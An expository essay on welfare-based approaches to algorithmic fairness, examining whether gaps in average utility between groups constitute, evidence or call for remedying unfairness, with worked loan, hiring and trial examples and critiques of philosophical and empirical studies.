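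A richer utility function can capture some of the damage. Suppose ten employers each make offers to half of all candidates at random. If the employers choose independently, only about one candidate in 1,000 gets no offers. If they all use the same tool, which gives every employer the same answer about each candidate, half of the candidates get none. The expected number of offers is five in both cases, so counting offers doesn't reveal the difference. A utility of 1 for having at least one offer and 0 for having none does reveal it, because the average falls from 0.999 to 0.5. But the average falls by the same amount in every group, so there is still no gap between groups.

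**Disrespect** can be harder to capture, because whether it lowers utility can depend on the theory of welfare. If a lender's staff are rude to applicants from group B, we can subtract the distress from their utility. But suppose the staff only write contemptuous comments in confidential files, and their decisions are unaffected. Group B then loses nothing if utility means pleasure, but may lose something if it means getting what you prefer, because most people would prefer that others not despise them, even in secret.

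Using a protected trait may wrong someone even when it doesn't harm their group. Suppose a lender approves women and men at the same rate under a single rule, then switches to a separate rule for each sex. Ten women lose loans they would have got and ten others gain them, so the approval rate for women is unchanged. If the rate for men also stays the same, there is still no gap, but the ten women who lost loans can object that the lender rejected them because of their sex.

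Some people would reply that using sex isn't wrong in itself. Zafar and colleagues support this with a case in which one feature predicts success for women and another predicts it for men. The most accurate rule that ignores sex rejects every man. The most accurate rule that ignores sex and equalizes approval rates rejects women who would succeed. Separate rules for men and women are more accurate than either, and give both groups more favourable decisions than the equal-rates rule, though the law often forbids them. Someone who judges decisions only by welfare has no objection to the use of sex in itself, but someone who thinks people have a right not to have their sex count against them needs a principle that can't be derived from average utility.

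**Historical theories of justice** reject comparisons of present welfare more completely. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a distribution is just if people acquired what they have through fair acquisition, voluntary transfer or the correction of past injustice. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have average utilities of 7 and 3. If each member of B then gains 2 by defrauding a different member of A, who loses 2, both groups average 5, but the fraud that closed the gap was unjust.

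We could subtract what people are entitled to, as we earlier subtracted what they deserve. Group A would then have −2 and group B would have 2, so we could see the fraud. But if one member of group A cheats another, the gains and losses cancel and the group's average stays the same. We would also need to know the whole history to know what to subtract.

Equal treatment today can also perpetuate the effects of history. Kong imagines a philosophy department that admits ten of its 30 white male applicants and one of its three Black female applicants. The admission rates are equal, but by one 2016 estimate only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate in the United States. If exclusion discouraged people from applying, a gap appears when we compare everyone who might have applied.

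We can try to represent any wrong as a gap in average utility by assigning −1 to everyone who suffers it and 0 to everyone else. If a lender insults 30% of group A and 10% of group B, the gap is −0.2. But if it insults 30% of both groups, the gap is zero, even though with 100 people in each group it insults 60 people instead of 40. The −1 may also have nothing to do with how well off anyone is. We assigned it because we had already decided that insults are wrong, so the gap can't be our reason for thinking so.

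### Narayanan's category-error argument

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that statistical comparisons address the right subject. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he distinguishes two meanings of the claim that an algorithm is fair. The claim may describe the algorithm's statistical properties, in which case it has little bearing on what happens to people, and treating it as a claim about justice is "effectively a category error". It may instead describe the whole system of decision-making, which we can't assess without also knowing about the institution, the people subject to its decisions and the society around them. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) similarly faults formal fairness for analysing decision procedures in isolation.

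Part of this argument supports the welfare interpretation, which compares how people fare rather than what an algorithm predicts. When Kentucky introduced a risk assessment for defendants, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan cites, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the tool was more biased than the judges. The research found similar increases in release for both groups within each county. The disparity would have shown up in a comparison of actual releases across the state, but not in a comparison of risk scores.

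We can also answer Narayanan's point about automated hiring by widening the comparison. Employers use video interviews and personality games mostly to screen retail and call-centre workers, and rarely to hire the engineers and psychologists who build these tools. Fairness measures don't detect this difference because we usually apply them to one system at a time. If we compared the utility of everyone looking for work, we could include the burden of taking such a test.

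Other parts of the argument cannot be captured by changing the utilities or the groups. Narayanan reports that governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and with no opportunity to appeal. In the Netherlands, the cabinet resigned over the resulting scandal. Equalizing the rates of false accusation across groups would not have given anyone a way to challenge an accusation. A utility function can include the harm of being falsely accused, but people would have been owed a chance to appeal even if every group had fared equally badly.

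Narayanan also asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Some critics object to detaining anyone for a crime they might commit, because doing so fails to treat people as responsible for their choices. Narayanan takes no side on this objection. It applies equally to Black and white defendants, so comparing the two groups can't show whether it is right.

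This conclusion is narrower than the title of the essay suggests. Narayanan and two co-authors argued in an earlier book that differences in error rates are meaningful only as a diagnostic that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, and that nobody should treat fairness measures as constraints to satisfy. A diagnostic can be useful even if it misses a problem, but a zero gap does not prove that the people subject to a decision have no grounds for complaint.

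## A gap in average utility without unfairness

Equal averages don't prove that a decision is fair. Whether unequal averages prove that it is unfair depends on what a gap is supposed to show. There are three possible claims:

- The gap *constitutes* unfairness, so that decisions which leave one are unfair for that reason alone.
- The gap is *evidence* of unfairness, for example in the data or in how the groups were treated earlier.
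- The gap is a *reason to redistribute*, whether or not anybody has acted unfairly.

One can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. Most of the philosophical debate is about the claim that gaps constitute unfairness, because a single good counterexample would refute it.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden offers such a counterexample in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person gets a biased coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. A program predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each person's coin as their score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other method can be expected to do as well, and the program doesn't use the room assignments.

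Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Predicted heads, landed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed tails | 7 | 6 |

Ten of the 20 coins land heads in each room. Base rates are therefore equal, and the usual conflicts between fairness measures don't arise. Even so, the program satisfies only the first of these eleven criteria:

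| Must be equal in both rooms | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration: each score matches the share of heads | Yes | Yes |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
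| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The rooms differ because most coins in room A are clear cases, while all the coins in room B are close to 0.5. A program that reads every label the same way will make more mistakes on borderline coins.

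### The welfare gap between the rooms

So far the program only makes predictions, which don't affect anyone's welfare. Hedden suggests adding payoffs that depend on the prediction and the toss, and thinks there would still be no unfairness. Suppose that a heads prediction gets you a loan, and that you repay it if your coin lands heads. With our usual utilities of 10 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default and 0 for a rejection, the averages are:

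- Room A: (9 × 10 − 3 × 5) ÷ 20 = 3.75
- Room B: (6 × 10 − 4 × 5) ÷ 20 = 2.0

The gap is 1.75. For any utility function u(d, y), it equals 0.15 times the utility a loan adds for someone who would repay, minus 0.05 times the utility it adds for someone who would default. It is therefore zero only if a loan adds three times as much utility for defaulters as for repayers. If a heads prediction led to detention instead of a loan, and detention lowered everyone's utility by 1, the gap would be 0.10 in room B's favour.

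Setting the cutoff to benefit borrowers would narrow the gap but not close it. A loan to someone with a 0.4 coin has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, so these people would be better off with loans. If they received loans, room B's average would rise to 2.5, which is still 1.25 below room A's.

A person's expected utility doesn't depend on which room they are in. In either room, it is 6.25 for someone with a 0.75 coin and 4 for someone with a 0.6 coin. Average utility differs between the rooms only because the rooms contain different coins.

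### Does the argument apply to social groups?

Applied to welfare, the argument has three premises:

1. The program treats nobody unfairly because of their room.
2. Its decisions leave a gap in average utility between the rooms.
3. If gaps between groups constituted unfairness, any decisions that left one would treat people unfairly because of their group.

A gap in average utility therefore does not constitute unfairness. Hedden considers the program perfectly fair, so he also rejects the weaker view that a violation is always somewhat unfair but can be outweighed.

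A luck egalitarian could object to the first premise, since nobody deserves a bad coin. But this complaint is about the coin a person has, whichever room they are in. The people with 0.125 coins are in the better-off room, yet they have more to complain about than the people with 0.6 coins.

Comparing only people with equal claims doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. If everyone who would repay has an equal claim, their average utility is 9 in room A and 6 in room B, so the gap grows to 3. If claims depend on the label, people with equal claims get equal treatment and the gap disappears. Basing claims on the label brings the welfare comparison close to calibration, the one criterion the program satisfies, but it gives up equal opportunity, which bases claims on what people would actually do.

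Another reply is that the rooms are not socially significant. Hedden agrees that nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and that rooms don't influence coins the way race and sex influence people's lives. But he answers that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness. He also extends the case to real behaviour, such as defaulting on loans, where background injustice may have affected who defaults. If we sort borrowers into rooms at random, the program may again violate the criteria without treating anyone unfairly because of their room.

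This refutes the claim that a gap between *any* two groups is unfair, but not the narrower claim that a gap between races or sexes is unfair, because the groups in both versions are random. Someone who makes the narrower claim still has to explain what is special about race and sex. If the answer is a history of mistreatment, a gap is unfair because of what caused it, and a gap with an innocent cause might not be unfair.

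### A student with the wrong grade

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues specifically against equal false positive rates. In his example, a teacher grades two sections of a course in which every paper deserves either an A or a B:

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers given a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers given a B that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |

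In each section, 80% of the Bs are correct. But 40% of the students who deserve an A in section 2 get a B, compared with 10% in section 1. Filbert, one of the four in section 2, complains that being in this section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long's reply has three premises:

1. A higher false positive rate in your group gives you no reason to wish you were in the other group.
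2. If a difference between groups gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain of procedural unfairness because of it.
3. If nobody can complain of it, the difference isn't enough to make the procedure unfair.

The teacher would have given Filbert's paper the same grade in section 1, so he has no reason to wish he were there. If the teacher had graded section 1 a little more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were wrong, Filbert should even prefer section 2. Yet section 2 would still have the higher false positive rate, at 40% compared with 15% in section 1.

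However, the figures alone don't establish that the teacher treated both sections alike. They imply that 18 of the 20 papers that deserved an A in section 1 got one, but only 6 of the 10 in section 2. The good papers in section 2 may have been closer to the borderline, in which case Filbert has no complaint about his section, or the teacher may have been tired when grading them, in which case he does. If an A is worth 1 and a B is worth 0, the average welfare of students who deserve an A is 0.3 higher in section 1 either way.

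Long also imagines courts using COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. COMPAS has a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, so to equalize the rates, a court would have to raise the cutoff for them and refuse some of them money that equally risky white defendants would get. In a comparison of welfare, cash does count as a benefit and detention as a burden, but a comparison limited to this decision still shows a gap in favour of Black defendants. Anyone who thinks closing this gap would be unjust needs to compare how people's lives go overall.

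Long thinks equal error rates seem fair because we confuse them with a fair lottery. Suppose a caving trip is safe only for people under six feet tall, and the organizers know that 50 men and 100 women qualify for 120 places. Each of these 150 people should then have the same 20% chance of being left out. (Long mistakenly prints 25%.) If the organizers instead have to guess heights from stride length, they can equalize the error rates only by using different cutoffs for men and women who are equally likely to be too tall.

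Long thinks utilities matter to fairness because they help set the cutoff. With our loan utilities, for example, a loan is good for the borrower if the chance of repayment is above one third. If mistakes harm one group more, as pretrial detention may harm Black defendants more, that group may need a different cutoff. On this view, a fair lender gives each applicant's interests their proper weight, whatever the group averages turn out to be.

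### Hiring without calibration

Hedden and Long both keep calibration as a requirement of fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that we don't require it in ordinary hiring. His example has 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because past discrimination kept women from getting experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones correctly, whatever their sex:

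| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Judged qualified, and are | 162 | 18 |
| Judged qualified, but are not | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those judged qualified who are | 83.5% | 27.3% |

Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass, because changing an applicant's sex would never change the verdict. But its verdict that someone is qualified is much more reliable for men. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that three plausible claims can't all be true:

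- Lack of calibration is not unfair bias in hiring.
- Hiring and sentencing don't differ in this respect.
- Lack of calibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

He rejects the claim about sentencing. To defend the claim about hiring, he imagines that the committee gives every man five extra points. The verdicts might still be more reliable for men, so a defender of calibration would have to say that the process was biased against men, even though it gave them a bonus. He then considers several differences between hiring and sentencing, such as the use of software or the fact that courts belong to the state. He finds that none explains why calibration should matter in only one of them, but admits that this isn't conclusive.

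He then applies Long's argument to calibration. An unqualified man might complain that a larger share of the women judged qualified are unqualified. But an unqualified woman has the same 10% chance of being judged qualified as he does, so he has no reason to wish he were one. As a compromise, Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that a lack of calibration is unfair unless it results from different base rates.

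The example is less damaging to Hedden than it may seem. Because the committee gives verdicts, not probabilities, it violates predictive parity rather than calibration, and Hedden's program violates predictive parity too. Hedden and Lippert-Rasmussen do disagree about scores. Suppose the coins had no labels, but we knew that every coin in room A had a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. The only calibrated scores would then be based on people's rooms. If we had to choose, Hedden would be inclined to use the rooms and keep calibration. For the committee, this would mean trusting a woman's application less than an identical one from a man, which Lippert-Rasmussen thinks a fair process avoids.

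If being judged qualified is worth 1, men's average utility is 0.388 and women's is 0.132. Unlike the gap between the rooms, this one has an unjust cause. The women can reasonably complain about whoever kept them from getting experience, even if the committee has treated them fairly.

The same distinction applies to Long's argument. A white defendant with the same record would get the same COMPAS score, but a Black defendant who had grown up white might have had a different record. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks Long could reply that we should judge procedural fairness by holding everything except race fixed, and that the wider comparison is a matter of social justice.

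### Why group fairness does not follow from justice

Could a theory of justice determine which gaps are unfair? Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, prove that it can't if all it provides is an account of what justifies inequality. Their example is a criminal trial, with three variables:

- J is what justifies unequal treatment. J = 1 if the defendant is innocent and 0 if guilty.
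- U is the defendant's utility. U = 1 for an acquittal and 0 for a conviction.
- X stands for all the facts that determine the verdict, from the evidence to the judge's mood. U = 1 if and only if X = 1.

A trait is *morally arbitrary* if it isn't part of J. A procedure is fair to two groups defined by such traits if

P(U = 0, given J and group 1) = P(U = 0, given J and group 2)

for both the innocent and the guilty. (The printed version of the condition for the innocent has a misprint.) Since U is utility, this requires equal average utility among people with equal claims. The procedure is *absolutely* group-fair if the condition holds for every morally arbitrary group, however we define it.

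Now take a court whose verdicts follow from the facts of each case without any randomness, and suppose that it convicts some innocent people and acquits others. The proof is short:

1. Divide the innocent defendants by X.
2. Those with X = 0 have a 100% chance of conviction, and those with X = 1 have no chance.
3. X is not the same as innocence, so it is a morally arbitrary trait.
4. The court is therefore unfair to the innocent people with X = 0.

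The same proof works for the guilty if the court convicts only some of them. So a court without randomness can be absolutely group-fair only if it is perfect, convicts everyone or acquits everyone. A court that convicted all the innocent and acquitted all the guilty would also qualify, but Cangiotti and Loi leave such perverse procedures aside. Tossing a coin for each defendant would be fair to every group, but the verdicts would not depend on guilt.

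The obvious objection to step 3 is that X includes the evidence, which is usually related to guilt and so hardly seems arbitrary. Cangiotti and Loi reply that sex might also correlate with guilt, and most people would still think it unfair to convict on that basis. This is a good reply if all we know about a trait is that it isn't guilt itself, but there are other reasons to treat evidence and sex differently, such as what people can control and how others have treated them. The proof shows that a theory of fairness has to include some of these reasons.

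The problem is manageable when the list of groups is short. In another of the paper's examples, with its misprints corrected, a court convicts 75% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent among both men and women. The court is fair with respect to sex, and it is still much more likely to convict guilty people than innocent people. However, 350 of the 725 convicted women are innocent, compared with 400 of the 1,900 convicted men, because a smaller share of the women on trial are guilty.

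One response to the proof is to abandon group fairness and just minimize the number of unjust verdicts. In their summary of the paper, Cangiotti and Loi prefer to look for a different theory of which groups matter. On the welfare interpretation, the proof implies that almost any imperfect system leaves a gap in average utility between some groups of equally deserving people. Unless all such systems are unfair, a gap can be unfair only between groups that we have some further reason to care about.

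### Gaps as evidence

Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* defends a more modest role for error rates. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe, but fairness is usually about what to do, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. Hellman therefore compares how a system balances false positives against false negatives in each group.

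In her example, 100 Greens and 100 Blues take a test for a disease. A positive result is right about 75% of the time in both groups. The false positive rate is 59% for Greens and 8% for Blues, while the false negative rate is 9% for Greens and 58% for Blues. If a parole system had the same numbers, the authorities would seem to worry mainly about releasing dangerous people when judging Greens, and mainly about detaining harmless people when judging Blues.

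Hellman accepts that this appearance can be misleading. If the police arrested 100 people at random, the balance of errors would be very different from that for 100 strong suspects, even if the court applied the same standard of proof to both. An imbalance therefore doesn't constitute unfairness. But it is a reason to investigate two possibilities:

- **The data may be biased.** Arrests are an imperfect record of crime. In a 1976 case about drinking ages, the US Supreme Court suggested that police arrested reckless young men for drunk driving but escorted young women home.
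- **The system may compound an earlier injustice.** Suppose that prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts this against them may be predicting accurately, but it makes them suffer again for a wrong that somebody did to them.

Both are more likely when a group has a history of mistreatment, so Hellman gives more weight to an imbalance between Black and white defendants than to one between Greens and Blues. She also thinks it justifies spending more on better data.

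Hedden agrees that a violation can be some evidence of unfairness. Its strength depends on how often fair systems produce the same result. Suppose that when base rates differ, 90% of fair systems and 99% of biased ones produce a noticeable gap. Finding a gap then raises the odds of bias by only a tenth. If base rates were equal and only 20% of fair systems produced a gap, but still 99% of biased ones, the odds would rise almost fivefold. A gap may therefore be weak evidence that a particular program is biased and still be a good reason to ask why the base rates differ.

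### Deviations from an ideal distribution

In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi apply an ideal of justice to individuals first, and compare groups only when a system falls short of it. They call it *structural injustice* when these deviations from the ideal fall unfairly on some groups. They think group fairness measures are meant to detect this injustice, with gaps between groups as the evidence for it.

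The result depends on the ideal from which we measure deviations. If everyone should be equally well off, the deviations for our original lender's two groups differ by 2.7, which is the ordinary welfare gap. If loans should go to exactly the people who would repay them, group A does slightly worse, as it did when we subtracted what people deserve. We can treat the gap of 2.7 as a sign of structural injustice against group B only if we already accept the ideal of equality.

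Even with the right ideal, unequal deviations from it may not be unfair. If only the people with heads coins should get loans, each room would ideally average 5. Room A falls short by 1.25 and room B by 3.0, although chance alone decided who went into which room. Hertweck and colleagues speak only of signs of structural injustice, and they warn against treating a passed test as proof of fairness. They compare demographic groups partly because patterns are easier to find among groups than among individuals, but rooms would be just as easy to compare. A pattern across demographic groups is more serious because it may come from systematic discrimination, and establishing that requires evidence about its causes.

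### Redistribution without fault

A gap may call for a remedy even if the decision-maker has done nothing wrong. Hedden compares prediction with a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. The city could exempt them, but he thinks it would be better to keep the charge and cut taxes for everyone on a low income. Similarly, a society can use a fair algorithm and deal with its consequences in other ways, such as by reforming the criminal justice system or changing what happens to people with high scores. Hellman agrees with the legal scholar Sandra Mayson that unequal error rates would matter less if a high-risk label led to support instead of jail. Green also looks beyond the algorithm itself and considers how it could support fairer public policy.

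These remedies may be politically impossible or beyond the powers of the company that makes the algorithm. Hedden accepts that there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm because of its effects. Some legal scholars take a similar view of the rules against practices that disproportionately burden one group. Benjamin Eidelson, whom Hedden cites, considers these rules a form of redistribution rather than a ban on a kind of discrimination.

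If the aim is to redistribute, the average gap may be a poor guide to who should benefit. A payment to everyone in room B would go to people with 0.6 coins, who can expect a utility of 4, and miss the people in room A with 0.125 coins, who get nothing. Payments based on coins would be better targeted. In the hiring case, the women lack experience because of discrimination against women, so a training programme for women would address the cause of the gap, although it would also benefit some who had never faced discrimination. This employer did not cause the problem, however, so it is unclear who should pay for the programme. Hedden doesn't settle what employers owe in such cases, but he notes that one might expect more of governments than of private companies.

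## How the utilities are chosen in practice

The utilities in most of our loan calculations follow a hypothetical example in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, in which applicants' representatives and experts agree on the values through discussion. A borrower who repays can carry out their plans (+10), and one who defaults ends up in debt (−5). A rejected applicant who would have repaid loses some time applying elsewhere (−1), and one who would have defaulted loses nothing (0).

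We left out the −1 for a good borrower who is rejected. Including it lowers our lender's gap only slightly, from 2.70 to 2.64. But a loss of 1 is realistic only if another bank will lend to that borrower. If that were true only for group A, and a good borrower in group B lost 10 by being rejected, the gap would be 3.18.

### Where the numbers can come from

**Expert judgement**, as in this example, is quick and can cover consequences that have no price. It leaves out whatever the experts haven't experienced or thought of, and it is hard to check. People can also reuse the numbers for purposes they weren't chosen for. *First-See-Then-Design* uses the same four values for 1,000 German credit records, and multiplies them by ten for 98,859 loan applications from another lender. It describes its values as illustrations rather than recommendations, but none of them comes from the borrowers in the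 data.

**Money** gives everyone the same unit, and researchers can often measure it, as with Fadina and Schmidt's figure of 170,000 for a college degree. But it leaves out stress and lost time, and a loss of $1,000 usually hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Spending can also be a misleading guide to need, because a group can have low costs when its members get too little care. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes an algorithm that used healthcare costs to identify patients with high medical needs and favoured white patients over Black patients.

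**Health measures** suit decisions about treatment. Disability-adjusted life years add the years lost to early death to the years lived with an illness or disability, weighted by severity. The weights usually come from surveys and run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, so ten years with a weight of 0.2 count as two years lost. The measure covers only health. It also gives a condition the same weight for everyone, although a hand injury matters more to a violinist than to most people.

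**Stated preferences** are what people say when you ask them. For loans, we could ask how sure of repaying you would have to be before you wanted one. If your answer is a probability q, then a repaid loan worth 10 and a rejection worth 0 imply

utility of a default = −10 × q ÷ (1 − q)

Someone who would want the loan only if their chance of repaying were above one half has a utility of −10 for default, and a threshold of two thirds gives −20. Our −5 corresponds to a threshold of one third, so it describes somebody who would still want the loan if they were almost twice as likely to default as to repay. Most people would probably want a higher chance of repaying before they took the loan.

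This method relies on people knowing what defaulting is like, but few do until it happens to them. Someone who can't otherwise pay the rent may accept terrible odds because rejection is so bad, and the formula would then treat default as a minor harm. The method also sets the utility of a repaid loan to 10 for everyone, so it assumes how one person's utility compares with another's rather than measuring it.

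### Reporting a range of gaps

If we don't know how bad a default is, we can calculate the gap for several values. For our original lender, the gap formula gives 2.4 plus 0.06 for each unit of harm from a default:

| Utility of a default | Chance of repaying at which a loan breaks even for the borrower | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| −5 | 33% | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
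| −10 | 50% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| −20 | 67% | 3.2 | −0.4 | 3.6 |

An auditor could report that group A is better off than group B by between 2.4 and 3.6, depending on the utility assigned to a default, in units where a repaid loan is worth 10. If that utility is below about −17, group B would be better off on average without the lending.

The range gets wider if defaults can harm the two groups differently. If the value of a default can be anything from 0 to −20 in each group separately, the gap could be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.2, still in favour of group A.

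In other cases, it is less clear which group is worse off. In the example where enforcing equal opportunity led to the loss of loans, group C had twice as many loans as group D before the regulator stepped in, but a quarter of group C's loans would end in default and none of group D's would. Over the same range of utilities for a default, the gap runs from 1.7 in favour of group C to 1.7 in favour of group D, and is zero when a default has a utility of −10. Reporting a single number would hide this uncertainty about which group is worse off.

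Policies can be easier to compare than groups. For example, reassigning our lender's loan officers, as considered earlier, reduces the gap by 1.7 whatever utility we assign to a default, because it doesn't change the number of defaults.

An auditor should also set the limits of the range before seeing the results and explain them, for example by citing borrowers' answers to the question about odds.

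### Separate utilities for applicants, lender and regulator

*First-See-Then-Design* gives the decision subjects one utility function and the decision-maker another. A regulator then compares the groups' average utilities, judging them either by equality or by maximin. The study uses five datasets, two of them synthetic, with these utilities for decision subjects:

| Data | Favourable decision, good outcome | Favourable decision, bad outcome | Unfavourable decision, good outcome | Unfavourable decision, bad outcome |
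|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit and German credit | 10 | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| Home Credit | 100 | −50 | −10 | 0 |
| Synthetic hiring | 8 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,559 intensive-care patients with sepsis | 100 | −40 | 100 | −20 |

For the sepsis patients, the decision is whether to use a ventilator and the good outcome is survival. According to the last row, survivors have a utility of 100 with or without a ventilator, and patients who die are 20 worse off if they were ventilated, so patients would do best if the hospital ventilated nobody. The model goes wrong by treating survival as settled before the decision, as we did with repayment, even though ventilators are used to change whether patients survive.

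In the German data, how much utility the lender gives up for fairness depends heavily on the regulator's theory of justice. With separate rules for men and women, the lender can score well on maximin and still keep about 98% of its maximum utility, but eliminating the gap between the two groups leaves it with less than 75%.

The study also finds that lotteries can help. Suppose one rule leaves a gap of 2 in favour of men and another a gap of 2 in favour of women. A lender that tosses a coin to choose between them has an expected gap of zero and an expected profit halfway between the two rules' profits. The experiments use more gradual lotteries, in which the chance of approval rises with the applicant's score.

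To measure what lotteries add, the study calculates the share of the area between the worst and best combinations of profit and fairness that a set of policies covers. With an egalitarian regulator and one rule for everybody, lotteries raised this share from 0.02 to 0.31 in the Home Credit training data and from 0.18 to 0.35 in the German training data. On German applicants held back for testing, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.31. Under maximin, lotteries made almost no difference.

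Two checks varied the utilities. In the German data, giving women a larger benefit from a repaid loan did not change the pattern. In the synthetic credit data, lotteries added nothing unless the lender gained more from a repaid loan than it lost on a default. According to the study, its findings depend on structural features, such as whether the lender's gain exceeds its loss, and not on exact values.

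But the structure depends on the values. For the German data, the study's table of utilities sets the lender's loss on a default at 1% of the loan. *A Justice-Based Framework*, which the study cites as the source of its numbers, has the lender losing the whole loan. At 10% interest on a one-year loan, the first assumption makes it profitable to lend to anyone with more than a 9% chance of repaying, while the second requires a chance above 91%. Under the second assumption, the loss is ten times the gain, and if the synthetic data are a guide, lotteries would then add nothing.

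### When the best policy rejects the best applicants

*Fairness vs Performance* looks for the best achievable combinations of fairness and decision-maker utility among all possible rules, including rules that treat groups differently. It proves that the best rules have a cutoff for each group, based on each person's probability of success. Surprisingly, the cutoff may be a maximum, so that only people below it get the favourable decision.

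The study's main example has two synthetic groups of equal size, with average success probabilities of 45% and 62.5%. The decision-maker gains 1 from each favourable decision that turns out well and loses 0.5 from each that turns out badly, so without a fairness requirement it would approve everyone whose probability of success is above one third. The study tested four million pairs of cutoffs under two assumptions about the people affected.

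If a favourable decision is worth 1 to everyone who gets it, all the best rules use minimum cutoffs. If it is worth 1 to those who succeed and −1 to those who fail, most of the best rules are very different. To get the gap in expected utility between the groups below about 0.18, the decision-maker rejects the people in the stronger group who are *most* likely to succeed.

The reason is that rejecting strong applicants is a cheap way to lower a group's average:

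| Chance of success | Expected utility of approval to the person | Expected gain to the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.40 |

To lower the group's total by 0.8, the decision-maker can reject one person whose chance is 90%, losing 0.85 in utility, or four people whose chances are each 60%, losing 1.60. Under the first assumption, each rejection lowers the total by 1 regardless of who is rejected, so the decision-maker loses less by rejecting the weaker applicant.

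When whole groups are compared, maximum cutoffs can be optimal only if a favourable decision helps people above some probability of success and harms those below it, or the reverse. Our loan utilities meet this condition. Counting a default as a harm is more realistic than ignoring it, but also requiring equality can produce a policy that few people would call fair. Maximin would avoid this kind of levelling down.

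The study did not test this reversal on real data. Its experiment on American census records, with 5,000 people for training and 40,222 for testing, measured fairness only by approval rates and performance by accuracy. The study found that an existing algorithm with no access to group membership still learned to apply roughly separate cutoffs to the two groups.

### What people choose when asked about utility

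*Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) tests whether thinking about utility changes which fairness measure people prefer. The 109 participants, who had an average age of 23 and backgrounds in science and engineering, came to a laboratory at the University of Zurich. They read about an employment agency that uses predictions to give job coaching to Black and white job seekers. Coaching costs $10,000 a person, and nobody finds work without it. People who find work earn $150,000, twice what they would otherwise get in benefits.

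The 54 people in the baseline group simply chose one of four measures. The 55 in the guided group answered two questions, and their answers determined the measure:

1. Who benefits? They could say everyone who gets coaching, only those who get coaching and then find work, or everyone about whom the prediction was right. Each outcome had to count as 0 or 1.
2. Who deserves to benefit? They could compare all job seekers, or only those who would find work if coached. The instructions gave cost-effectiveness as a possible reason for the second answer.

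| Measure | Baseline | Guided | Average fairness rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Statistical parity | 14 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 17 | 31 | 3.4 |
| Share of all job seekers who get coaching and find work | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |

The two groups clearly chose differently. Kandul and colleagues emphasize the last measure, which they consider best suited to comparing utility, and report a z-score of 3.28 for its increase. The z-score calculated from the counts is about 1.7, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

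The larger shift is towards equal opportunity, but the design could have produced it. Three of the six possible pairs of answers lead to that measure, so people answering at random would reach it half the time, compared with a quarter of the time in the baseline. The actual figures were 56% with guidance and 31% in the baseline. Kandul and colleagues acknowledge that the guided answers are consistent with random choice. In those answers, 25 people thought that only those who found work benefited, and 15 chose each of the other options, which is also consistent with firm disagreement.

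Guidance didn't change how fair people thought the agency's decisions were. Ratings were lower when the chosen measure showed a larger disparity, and Kandul and colleagues conclude that the size of the disparity mattered more than the measure. But each measure came with only one disparity, so the experiment can't really separate their effects.

None of this establishes which measure is morally right. Kandul and colleagues say that guidance leads to more informed and more justified choices, but to test that, they would need an independent way to tell which choices are justified. Cost-effectiveness is also an odd basis for desert. It may be a good reason to spend money on someone else, but a person isn't less deserving because coaching wouldn't help them. The participants were students judging a fictional agency in another country, and they had nothing at stake.

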